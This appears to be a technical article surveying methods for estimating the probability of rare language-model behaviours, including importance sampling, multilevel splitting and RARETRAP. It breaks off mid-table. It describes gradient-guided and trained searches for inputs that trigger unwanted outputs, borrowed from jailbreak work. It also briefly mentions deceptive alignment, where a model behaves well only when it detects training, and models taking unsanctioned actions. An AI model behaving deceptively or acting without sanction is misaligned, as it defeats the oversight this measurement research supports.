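# Estimating rare language model behaviours from model internals: from single tokens in small transformers to realistic behaviours

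## What do the small-model experiments estimate, and how?

Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a machine learning model produces a particular kind of output when that output is too rare to measure by running the model and counting. Engineers face the same problem with structural failures and collisions, and statisticians had developed most of the mathematics before anyone applied it to language models.

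For language models, the worry is partly about scale. Suppose a harmful response occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A safety test of a hundred thousand prompts will almost certainly miss it, but a service that answers a billion similar prompts a day will produce it about ten times daily. Prompts in deployment may also differ from those in the test. People who write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, look for the inputs that ordinary testing misses.

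The best-controlled experiments use very small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built a benchmark where they could find the true probabilities by brute force and use them to check estimates from methods that need less compute. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, and they presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

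A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network turns a prompt into activations, long vectors of numbers that each layer computes from the layer before. From the final activation, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. Chat systems usually pick the next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. Wu and Hilton use this method, called argmax decoding, throughout, so the same prompt always gives the same token.

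Their definition has three ingredients. An input distribution D specifies how likely each prompt x is. The model M maps a prompt to an output M(x). A check C returns 1 if the output has the property of interest, the target behaviour, and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

P = Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D.

In the benchmark, the target behaviour is outputting a single token t, so P is the probability that t has the highest logit. Argmax decoding is deterministic, so the only randomness comes from drawing the prompt from the input distribution D. P is therefore the total probability under D of the prompts that lead to t, and it depends on D as well as on the model and the token.

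Naive sampling draws n prompts from D, counts the hits and divides by n. The smallest nonzero estimate it can produce is 1/n. When P is far below 1/n, the chance of even one hit is only about nP, so the count will almost certainly be zero, whether P is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. A count of zero gives an upper bound on P of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, but doesn't show how far below that bound P lies. Even with a few hits the estimate is imprecise, because its relative error is about 1/√(nP). Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁸ to within 10% takes about ten billion prompts.

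### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton study three transformers, with one, two and four layers. Each has 512-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and was trained on web text and Python code.

The prompts are nonsense because each of the eight input distributions draws the token at each position independently. Each distribution has a fixed prompt length, between 21 and 34 tokens. In the "caps" distribution, prompts start with *He screamed: "* or *She screamed: "*, followed by capital-letter fragments and punctuation, such as ESOTTULEBOV.,WR!!IMITLEER. The "english" distribution draws words and punctuation according to their frequency in English text, producing prompts like "School not found from cm an in one to shooting everyone". The other six use hexadecimal strings, several kinds of Python fragment, Spanish tokens, and a fill-in pattern that pairs letters with words beginning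 with them.

To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution and counted how often each token ranked first. They then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. On the two larger models, the hexadecimal distribution had only 159 and 135 tokens in that range, so they used them all. The smallest reference values are imprecise. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, put the relative error at about 48% for a probability of 10⁻⁹, because 2³² prompts would be expected to produce only about four hits.

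Each method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many prompts, naive sampling has about an even chance of finding at least one that produces the target token if the token's probability is at the top of the range. The chance falls to about 0.7% at a probability of 10⁻⁷ and to one in fifteen thousand at 10⁻⁹. The budgets are only roughly equal, because two of the methods also need backward passes to compute gradients and must start afresh for every target token, whereas a third reuses one set of samples for all 256 targets. To avoid tuning the methods to the test distributions, Wu and Hilton developed them on four of the distributions and ran them on the other four only after fixing the design. The results were similar on both halves.

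### Sampling where the behaviour is common

Importance sampling gets around rarity by drawing prompts from a different distribution, the proposal, under which the behaviour is common, and then correcting for the change. Write p(x) for a prompt's probability under D and q(x) for its probability under the proposal. The probability we want is the sum of p(x) over all prompts that trigger the behaviour. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

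P = Σ p(x) · 1[M(x) = t] = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The right-hand side is an average over prompts from q. So one can sample from q, give each hit the importance weight p(x)/q(x) and each miss a zero, and take the mean. The result is unbiased for any proposal that gives some probability to every triggering prompt.

Suppose the model outputs t exactly when two particular positions both hold the word "blue", and "blue" has probability 1/10,000 at each. Then P is 10⁻⁸. Suppose also that the proposal raises the probability of "blue" to one half at both positions and leaves the other positions unchanged. A quarter of the prompts then produce t, each with weight (0.0001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the average weight over all prompts is 10⁻⁸, which equals P. Three hundred prompts are enough to estimate P to within about ten per cent,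 whereas naive sampling needs ten billion.

How many samples a proposal needs depends on its distance from the ideal one. The ideal proposal is D restricted to the prompts that trigger the behaviour. Every sample from it is a hit with weight exactly P, so a single draw would give the answer, but writing down the weight already requires knowing P. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that accurate estimation takes about

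exp( KL(ideal proposal ‖ actual proposal) )

samples, and that substantially fewer will fail. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(ideal probability / actual probability) over prompts from the ideal proposal. In the "blue" example that ratio is 4 on every triggering prompt, so a handful of samples gives the right order of magnitude. For naive sampling the actual proposal is D itself, the ratio is 1/P on every triggering prompt, and the rule gives 1/P samples, in agreement with the direct count.

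Chatterjee and Diaconis's bounds are tight when the log ratio stays near its average, but when it doesn't, the rule can give far too small a sample size. Suppose the model in the example also outputs t when two *other* positions both hold "green", again with total probability 10⁻⁸, and we keep the old proposal. The true P is now 2 × 10⁻⁸. The KL formula gives about 20,000 samples, but the proposal reaches the "green" prompts no more often than D does, so it would take around a hundred million draws to see one. A run of 20,000 will almost surely return 10⁻⁸, half the true value, and the spread will be small because the samples contain no trace of the missed prompts. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition: the sample size has to exceed, by a growing factor, the ratio at nearly every prompt from the ideal proposal,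 regardless of the average. For a related reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging convergence by the variance of the samples.

### Searching for prompts with gradients

Wu and Hilton's first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), builds a proposal of the "blue" kind automatically. It keeps the positions independent and makes helpful tokens more likely at each of them. To find out which tokens help, it uses the gradient of the target logit with respect to the prompt, treating each position as a vector with a 1 for the token present and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. One backward pass then gives, for every position and every possible replacement, a linear forecast of how far the swap would move the target logit. The average of these forecasts over many prompts is the score sᵢ of a token at position i, and the proposal is

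qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token) · exp( sᵢ(token) / T ).

The constant T is also called the temperature, but it has nothing to do with decoding. A small T concentrates probability on the few highest-scoring tokens, and a large T keeps the proposal close to D. Wu and Hilton chose T from nine values between 0.2 and 5, using more common tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

The scores are averages over prompts from the proposal, and the proposal depends on the scores, so ITGIS updates both iteratively. All scores start at zero, which makes the first batch naive sampling. After each batch of 256 prompts, ITGIS updates the scores using a running average of the gradients that gives more weight to recent batches. The updated scores define the proposal for the next batch. Each batch also produces an importance sampling estimate, and the final estimate is the mean over all 256 batches.

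ITGIS requires the prompt distribution to factorise, so that p(x) is a product of separate probabilities, one per position. The definition of qᵢ makes no sense without this, and real text does not factorise. Even in the benchmark, proposals with independent positions work less well when tokens matter in combination. Wu and Hilton mention a target logit that is high only if the last two tokens are the same. In the extreme case, the behaviour occurs exactly when two positions match and each is uniform over m tokens, so P is 1/m. The independent proposal closest to the ideal in KL divergence is then the original uniform distribution, so the sample-size rule gives m samples and the method gains nothing over naive sampling.

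Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) drops the independence. Its proposal weights whole prompts by the target logit they actually produce:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( target logit of x / T ).

Sampling directly from q is infeasible because the normalising constant is a sum over every possible prompt. MHIS instead takes a random walk through prompts that, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to q(x). Each step picks a random position in the prompt, computes the gradient of the target logit there, and draws a replacement token with probability proportional to pᵢ(token) · exp(gradient/T). A standard rule then accepts or rejects the new prompt by comparing q at the old and new prompts, correcting for any difference between the probability of proposing this move and that of proposing its reverse. Wu and Hilton borrowed the gradient-guided swap from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm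 for finding jailbreaks.

They ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and recorded the next 2,048, for a total of 65,536 prompts. These are far from independent, since consecutive prompts on a walk differ by at most one token. The importance weights do need the normalising constant, which MHIS estimates from the same prompts as one over the mean of exp(−target logit/T).

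At every step, MHIS uses the probability of each candidate token at the chosen position and the change in the whole prompt's probability when a token is swapped. If tokens are independent, both come from a lookup table. This doesn't work for natural text, where changing a word in the middle of a sentence alters the probability of everything after it. MHIS therefore requires token probabilities that take little compute to calculate. This is a weaker requirement than the factorised proposal of ITGIS, but realistic prompts may still not meet it.

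### Multilevel splitting

Another old technique approaches the rare event in stages and needs no importance weights at all. Multilevel splitting requires a score that rises as an input gets closer to triggering the behaviour. For a single token the natural choice is the margin, the target logit minus the highest of the other logits, and the behaviour occurs once the margin passes zero. For increasing thresholds L₁, L₂, …, up to zero,

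P = Pr(score ≥ L₁) · Pr(score ≥ L₂ given score ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(score ≥ 0 given the threshold before it).

A probability of 10⁻⁸ becomes a product of eight factors of 0.1, each of which is easy to estimate from a thousand samples. One draws a thousand inputs, sets L₁ at the score that the top hundred reach, discards the other nine hundred, and copies the survivors until there are a thousand again. Each copy then takes a series of small random moves, under the same kind of acceptance rule as in MHIS, with the extra condition that its score may not fall below L₁. The procedure then repeats from these thousand reasonably fresh inputs above the first threshold. If the threshold reaches zero after eight rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁸.

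*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to neural networks well before the language model work. One test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 500 formal properties, 172 of which some input could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172. Naive sampling with ten billion inputs missed eight of the rarest and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. The paper also tested splitting on image classifiers with up to about two million parameters, and the estimates agreed with those from naive sampling wherever naive sampling was feasible.

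The inputs in those tests were continuous. A pixel can change very slightly, while the smallest possible change to text replaces a whole token and may change the score by any amount. Splitting saves samples but can still need many network evaluations. With ten thousand inputs and a thousand moves each, the setting Webb and colleagues used on the collision network, one level takes up to ten million evaluations, far beyond a budget of 65,536. Wu and Hilton left splitting out of their comparison. Parulekar and Liu later tested it on the same benchmark with GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), which applies splitting to a distribution fitted to activations instead of to prompts.

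### Fitting the final activations

ITGIS, MHIS and splitting over inputs all have to find triggering inputs, and they return zero if the search fails. Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with a model that outputs the SHA-256 cryptographic hash of its prompt. Finding a prompt with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Activation extrapolation is an attempt to do something similar with a real network, by fitting a distribution to its activations or logits on ordinary prompts and estimating the rare probability from the distribution's tail.

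Their main method of this kind is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It starts from the final activation, which consists of 512 numbers. Each of the model's logits is a weighted sum of these numbers, so token t has the largest logit exactly when 48,261 linear inequalities hold, one for each other token. The activations that satisfy all of them form a single convex region, and P is the probability that the final activation falls in that region.

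QLD goes about it like this:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 ordinary prompts and store the final activations.
2. Whiten them, that is, shift and rescale the space so that every direction has the same variance and different directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest vector in the whitened space that makes the model output t. If the activations followed a bell curve, this would be the likeliest way for t to occur.
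4. Split every stored activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the fraction of combinations that land in the region where t wins.

The last step turns 65,536 real activations into 2³² synthetic ones, as many as the prompts behind the reference values. It can count the synthetic activations that fall in the region without checking each one. Because the region is convex, the values of a that put the synthetic activation inside it for any given b form a single interval, and once the a's are sorted, counting those in the interval is fast.

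The gain from recombining depends on how much a and b each contribute to the behaviour. Wu and Hilton consider a toy case where a and b are independent standard normal variables. If the behaviour depends on a alone, recombining doesn't help, and estimating a probability of 10⁻⁸ still takes about 10⁸ samples. About 10⁴ are enough if both contribute equally, and about 28,000 if one counts twice as much as the other. QLD looks for an especially influential direction for a because a has only one dimension and b has 511. Along an ordinary direction, b would almost entirely determine whether the behaviour occurs.

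QLD also treats a and b as independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, a number drawn symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely. If large values of a tend to come with particular kinds of b, the synthetic activations include combinations that the model never produces, and taking more samples does not remove the resulting error. Wu and Hilton saw this when they gave QLD many more samples than the budget allows. It improved for a while and then levelled out, still performing worse than the search methods.

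ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the team's own plain-language account, points out that QLD would run unchanged on any input distribution one can sample from. Its more restrictive assumption is that one final activation determines whether the event occurs. This is true for a single token, but a paragraph involves hundreds of final activations, each depending on the tokens the model has already written, and no single region of a 512-dimensional space corresponds to "this paragraph is harmful".

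Wu and Hilton added Gaussian Logit Difference as a simple baseline. It fits a bell curve to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often the gap would reach zero. In practice, they replaced the exact tail formula with a similar one whose constants they fitted on each distribution.

### Scores and ranking

Wu and Hilton compared the methods using the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio, so an estimate ten times too high gives the same loss whether the true probability is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. It penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low gives 6.7, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. Because the search methods often return zero, Wu and Hilton first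 passed every method's output x through a fitted curve, a·xᶜ + b, choosing the constants to minimise the loss and testing each token on a curve fitted to the others.

The table below shows their results, averaged over the three models and eight distributions. The last two columns give the uniform error that would produce each loss.

| Method | Average loss | Same as always too high by | Same as always too low by |
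|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.56 | 12 times | 3.9 times |
| ITGIS | 1.66 | 13 times | 4.1 times |
| QLD | 1.98 | 19 times | 4.5 times |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.45 | 30 times | 5.1 times |
| Best constant guess | 2.57 | 34 times | 5.2 times |

The constant guess replaces naive sampling, which would return zero for nearly every token. Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and the Gaussian baseline hardly beats the constant guess. None of the margins is large, given that the probabilities span four orders of magnitude. Results also vary a good deal around these averages. MHIS does best on the hexadecimal and fill-in prompts, ITGIS is clearly best on the Spanish ones, and which of the two does better depends on the model's depth.

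Wu and Hilton found the same overall ranking when they repeated the comparison with squared error in the log probability, but they again fitted a curve to the estimates. Parulekar and Liu object that the fit uses the true probabilities, which would be unknown outside a benchmark. They scored the raw estimates instead, using a loss that stays finite at zero, and the ranking changed when the loss was set to treat over- and underestimates about equally. On Python prompts ending in a colon, the one-layer losses were 58 for QLD, 127 for MHIS and 279 for ITGIS, and QLD beat both search methods on all four development distributions for the one- and two-layer models. Some of the difference may arise because Parulekar and Liu also fixed a numerical bug in the public QLD code that had made it perform worse. Most of it probably arises because the search methods often find no triggering prompt for the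 rarest tokens and give an estimate of zero, while QLD gives a nonzero estimate that tends to be too high. Which error is worse depends on what the estimate is for, and it is safest to apply the published ranking only to estimates already calibrated against the true probabilities.

Wu and Hilton name two main limits of their set-up. First, they draw each token of a prompt independently, which ITGIS requires by definition and which makes MHIS convenient to run. They suggest taking prompts from a separate generative model instead and adapting the methods. Second, every target behaviour is a single token produced at temperature 0, and anyone who wanted to prevent a particular token could filter it out. They write that the behaviours people worry about are more likely to involve long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world, as when a model forms a plan and carries it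 out.

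## Can the search for inputs work on natural text?

In ordinary writing, each word depends on the words around it. Wu and Hilton instead drew each prompt token independently, and both of their search methods take advantage of this independence.

ITGIS requires the tokens in a prompt to be independent, because it reweights each position separately. Drawing every position from overall word frequencies would meet this requirement but approximate natural text poorly. The proposal would produce jumbled sequences of words, almost all of which have practically no probability as natural text. Nearly every importance weight would then be close to zero, and the estimate would depend on the few samples that happened to be plausible sentences.

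MHIS, the gradient-guided random walk, still works in principle, but each step costs more, because a lookup table no longer gives the probability of a changed prompt. Suppose that the prompts come from a language model that writes from left to right. (Call it the prompt model, to keep it apart from the model under test.) Swapping the token at position i then multiplies the prompt's probability by

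p(x′)/p(x) = ∏ p(x′ⱼ | x′₁ … x′ⱼ₋₁) / p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁), taken over all positions j ≥ i.

Computing this requires running the prompt model over the altered prompt at every step, which adds 98,304 forward passes for the benchmark's 32 walks of 3,072 steps. If the prompt model is about as large as the tested model, and a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, total compute rises by about a third.

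Choosing the replacement token can take far more computation. MHIS favours tokens that are likely at the chosen position, which in natural text depends on the words on both sides. A left-to-right model would need a separate pass for every candidate in the vocabulary. Masked language models, which learn to fill in blanks, give an approximate answer in one pass, and *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (2021) used them to propose steps in this way. But it also used the masked model to score the whole text, which took one pass per position. At that rate, the benchmark's walks would need nearly three million passes for a 30-token prompt. Using a masked model to propose the token and a left-to-right model to score the result takes less computation. The acceptance rule corrects for bad proposals by rejecting them, but each rejection leaves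 the walk where it was.

### Walks that get stuck

A more serious problem is that the walk may hardly move. For example, in a distribution over two-word prompts, "New York" and "San Francisco" might each have probability 0.4999, while "New Francisco" and "San York" have 0.0001 each. At every step, the walk picks one of the two words at random and redraws it given the other. From "New York", redrawing the first word gives "San" with probability 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and redrawing the second gives "Francisco" with the same probability. So the walk reaches a mixed pair about once in 5,000 steps. From there it is equally likely to go back or on to the other city, so it crosses between the cities about once in 10,000 steps.

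If the two words were independent, each pair would have probability 0.25 and getting from one city to the other would take eight steps on average. That is the situation in the benchmark. When the words are dependent, about three quarters of walks of 3,072 steps never cross.

Choosing better words to try barely helps. Every crossing has to pass through a mixed pair, and the acceptance rule keeps the walk's time in each prompt proportional to that prompt's probability, so the walk can spend only 0.02% of its steps in mixed pairs.

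To see the effect on an estimate, suppose the four probabilities describe the distribution that MHIS is trying to sample. San Francisco prompts trigger the target behaviour, and they make up half of this distribution, compared with one in a million under the original. All 32 walks almost certainly start in New York. After the usual burn-in, about 17% of the recorded prompts would be San Francisco ones, on average, instead of 50%. Getting close to the right share would take a burn-in of well over ten thousand steps, and nothing in the New York samples would show that it was needed.

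The example is artificial, but people who sample text have run into the same problem. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) describes turning "How are you?" into the more Shakespearean "How art thou?". A walk that edits one token at a time has to go through "How art you?", which the acceptance rule will probably reject because it is ungrammatical. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) notes that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with a poor starting point or poor proposed steps, and that high-dimensional spaces such as long token sequences make this worse.

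### Independent slots in ordinary sentences

Text can read naturally and still have independent parts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used school arithmetic problems with blanks. In one, a person sees a fish of a certain length with several remoras attached, and the model must work out the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the fish's. The person's name, the kind of fish and the three numbers vary independently and uniformly. Kim and colleagues used nine such templates, each with about 100,000 versions. They could run every version, which gave them reference values for checking their estimates.

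The target behaviour was a wrong answer, decided by a majority vote among K responses to the same problem. The search for problems that cause it used the cross-entropy method, an older technique that does much the same job as ITGIS without gradients. The method starts with a uniform distribution for each blank. In each round, it draws a batch of problems and shifts each blank's distribution a tenth of the way towards the values in the problems the model got wrong, weighting each failure by its importance weight. After ten rounds, it mixes the learned distribution with the original one and uses the mixture as the proposal. If the original makes up a tenth of the mixture, no importance weight can exceed 10.

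The search works because the failures cluster. On a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. On another template, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. With sixteen votes per problem, naive sampling on that template needed 156 times as many problems as the search for an equally narrow confidence interval. With four votes, it needed about the same number as the search, because individual slips outweighed the systematic error. On the other templates, the ratio never exceeded about 17 and was usually below five.

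The failure rates were also much higher than the probabilities in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. On the fish problem they ranged from 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b to 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The method would have trouble starting at much lower rates, because it updates the proposal only after a batch that contains failures. The largest batches held 100,000 problems. If the failure rate were 10⁻⁸, ten of them would contain no failure about 99% of the time, and the method would amount to naive sampling. ITGIS and MHIS can search for inputs that raise the target logit even before they find one that produces the target token. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures, and they expect little benefit where a model's errors are spread out.

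### Rewriting phrases and drawing whole prompts

One way to help a walk move through text without a template is to change several words in a single step. In *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler*, each step selects part of a sentence and can replace more than one token there. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), a step keeps a randomly chosen opening stretch of the current text and rewrites the rest.

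The second kind of move has a convenient property when the prompt model itself does the rewriting. The probability of the new ending appears both in the prompt's probability and in the probability of proposing it, and the two cancel. If the choice of where to cut doesn't depend on the text, the walk accepts the new prompt with probability

min(1, exp(change in target logit / T)),

and it no longer needs to score the text at all. In the two-city example, half the steps would redraw both words and the walk would change city about once in four steps.

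The drawback is that the new ending is ordinary text, which seldom triggers a rare behaviour. Once a walk finds a prompt with a high target logit, a long rewrite will usually lower the logit and be rejected. Short rewrites preserve more of the progress but run into the old barriers again. The gradient is also less useful, since it predicts the effect of only one swap at a time, and every rewritten token requires another pass through the prompt model. *Reasoning with Sampling* reduces the problem of bad starting points by using a series of intermediate distributions, where samples from one serve as starting points for the next. This series resembles the stages of multilevel splitting, but each stage needs a separate set of walks. All of these samplers were built to write better text, and how accurately they would estimate a rare probability is an open question.

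The other option is to drop the walk and sample each prompt independently. One could fine-tune a copy of the prompt model to write triggering prompts more often and use the copy as the proposal. To get a prompt's importance weight, one would divide the original model's probability for each token by the copy's and multiply these ratios together, which takes one pass through each model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) builds proposals like this for a model's responses, either by changing the model's parameters or by adding trained offsets to its activations, and the importance weights are calculated the same way for prompts.

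*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train "investigator" models to write triggering prompts. These prompts made a target model output a given string, or behave in a way that matched a written description, more than 80% of the time. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method (a search for prompts that make a model misbehave) can be used for importance sampling if the probability ratios can be computed. They can be computed for an investigator because it is a language model.

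But a high success rate is not enough for a good estimate. An investigator could score 100% by writing small variations on a single prompt and never write the other prompts that trigger the behaviour, much as the proposal in the earlier example missed the "green" prompts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this under-covering. When a neglected prompt is sampled, its importance weight is enormous. Mixing in the original prompt model, as Kim and colleagues did with their templates, caps the weights, but it finds the neglected prompts no faster than naive sampling does.

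Small mismatches also add up over a long prompt. Suppose the tuned copy's KL divergence from the ideal proposal is only 0.05 per token, in natural-log units. For a 200-token prompt the total is 10, and Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule gives a sample size of about e¹⁰, or 22,000. For 400 tokens the total is 20 and the sample size is nearly 500 million. The benchmark prompts had at most 34 tokens, so this hardly mattered there.

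### Prompts from a continuous space

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that avoids both the scoring problem and the stuck walk by sampling random vectors instead of random text. It draws a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers and converts it into a prompt by a fixed procedure. The random walk moves through the space of vectors, where it can take small steps and the probability density is known exactly.

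The recipe relies on a second language model, the surrogate, which may be much smaller than the model under test. Like any language model, the surrogate represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. For each of 40 prompt positions, RARETRAP computes a point in the surrogate's embedding space,

e_ℓ = μ + C^½ Q R_ℓ z,

and picks the token whose embedding lies nearest. Here R_ℓ is a random rotation specific to position ℓ, Q carries the 200 numbers into the larger embedding space, and μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings. The rotations and Q are drawn once and then stay fixed. One z therefore determines all 40 tokens together, and the probability of a prompt is the probability that z falls in the region that produces it. Nobody has to calculate that number, because the walk only needs the density of z.

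RARETRAP sends finished text to the model under test, so it works on commercial models available only through an interface. It scores each response for severity and applies multilevel splitting to the scores. Eshra and colleagues used two scores. One is the number of tokens in the response, with a threshold of 20,000 in most tests. The other measures repetition on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the share of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences, with a threshold of 0.99.

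A run begins with 200 random prompts. If at least 20 of them cross the threshold, the behaviour isn't rare and RARETRAP reports the plain frequency. Otherwise it extends the set to 1,000 and begins splitting. At each level it keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe responses, which sets a new cut-off, and takes nine random steps in z from each. Each level therefore takes 900 evaluations, so the runs used 200, 1,900, 2,800 or 3,700 in total. Nine steps take far less compute than the thousand that Webb and colleagues used, but they leave the new samples much closer to the old ones.

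Eshra and colleagues made 40 estimates across ten open-weight models, and the first 200 prompts were enough for 16 of them. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on every prompt. The lowest of the 40 estimates was 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, for repetition in Qwen3-14B. The two proprietary models were tested only for output length. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimates were 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ at a 20,000-token threshold with high reasoning effort and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ at a 6,000-token threshold with medium effort. Each Claude estimate took 3,700 evaluations. At the lower rate, naive sampling with that many prompts would produce less than one hit on average.

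Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five RARETRAP runs with naive sampling in four configurations, and each average fell within the 95% confidence interval. They claim accuracy only within the range those comparisons cover, and say they have not validated much smaller probabilities. They also note that tied scores can bias the estimates, for example when different vectors give the same prompt. One set-up on Qwen3-14B gave no estimate when z had 100 numbers instead of 200. It went through six levels, one of which failed to raise the cut-off.

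The prompts are strings of characters from many scripts, with no recognisable request. Models often wrote that the text was unreadable, then kept analysing it until they hit the limit. OLMo-3-7B ended one response with a long run of lion emoji. Anthropic's model received only some of the prompts, because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones. RARETRAP makes the walk easy by using a distribution that suits it, but that distribution is very different from anything people type.

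### One model, many probabilities

Changing the surrogate changes which prompts are likely, which changes the estimates. The table gives the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens for six of the models, first with the model's own embeddings and then with those of Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model under test | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
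| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.0093 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0039 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |

Eshra and colleagues describe the effect as up to two orders of magnitude, but the largest gap between surrogates in their results is about 59-fold, for Nemotron. Neither surrogate gives consistently higher values. The values also vary with prompt length. For repetition in Qwen3-14B with its own embeddings, they were 0.0037 for 20-token prompts, 0.00041 for 40-token prompts and 0.012 for 80-token prompts.

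They recommend fixing the surrogate, the prompt length and the size of z when comparing models. This makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to the chosen prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had nearly the same probability of extreme repetition, 5.7% and 5.0%. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the probabilities were 0.61% and 0.088%, a sevenfold difference. Sampling error may account for part of that difference, but someone choosing the safer model would draw different conclusions from the two tests.

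More ordinary prompts show the same dependence. In the arithmetic experiments by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed on 2.59% of the versions of one template and 0.0328% of another, a 79-fold difference between two kinds of school problem. Leaving the fraction 2/7 out of the juggling problem would have cut gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on it by about four fifths. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour closer to the usual safety concerns. They varied 12 features of the situation in 11 test environments and measured how often 23 language models took unsanctioned actions. Features with no strategic relevance explained about as much of the variation as strategic ones.

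The probability of a rare behaviour therefore depends on both the model and the input distribution. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) explains that many recent methods avoid choosing a distribution by fixing a single prompt and estimating how often the model's random responses to it show the behaviour. That is a different quantity, and it doesn't include how likely anyone is to send the prompt.

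An estimate under one distribution can still limit the probability under another, provided the first covers the second. If D gives every prompt at least a fraction c of its probability in deployment, then a behaviour with probability P under D has probability at most P/c in deployment. Wu and Hilton suggest something like this for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only when clues in its input indicate that it is in training. Their distribution would be wide enough to give some probability to any input the model could meet in deployment. Such a wide distribution makes estimation harder, because with c = 10⁻⁴, showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million deployed prompts requires P to be below 10⁻¹⁰. RARETRAP's strings make c practically zero for ordinary English questions, so its estimates put no useful limit on how often the behaviour occurs when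 people ask them.

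## What changes when the behaviour is a whole response?

A chat model that picks its tokens at random can answer one prompt in many ways, so a behaviour can be rare for two different reasons. The prompts that trigger it may seldom arrive, or the model may seldom give the bad response to a prompt that arrives every day. Write D(c) for the probability of prompt c and Q(c) for its query risk, the probability that a randomly sampled response to c shows the target behaviour. The overall probability is then

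P = Σ D(c) · Q(c), summed over all prompts c.

If P is one in a million, one prompt in a million might trigger the behaviour every time, or every prompt might trigger it once in a million tries. Someone who repeats an ordinary prompt often enough will see the behaviour in the second case but never in the first.

Wu and Hilton's benchmark uses argmax decoding, so Q(c) is either 0 or 1, and a behaviour is rare only because the prompts that produce it are rare. The same is true of RARETRAP, because Eshra and colleagues also turned off random sampling. Most other work on larger models holds the prompt fixed and estimates Q(c).

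Sampling only one response per prompt can miss much of this risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight chat models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. None used a jailbreak. They generated one response to each request at temperature 0, then 10,000 at temperature 1, where the model samples each token with the probability it assigns. A judge, a small language model trained to grade how much a response helps with the request, scored each response from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

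| Model | One response at temperature 0 | 10,000 responses at temperature 1 |
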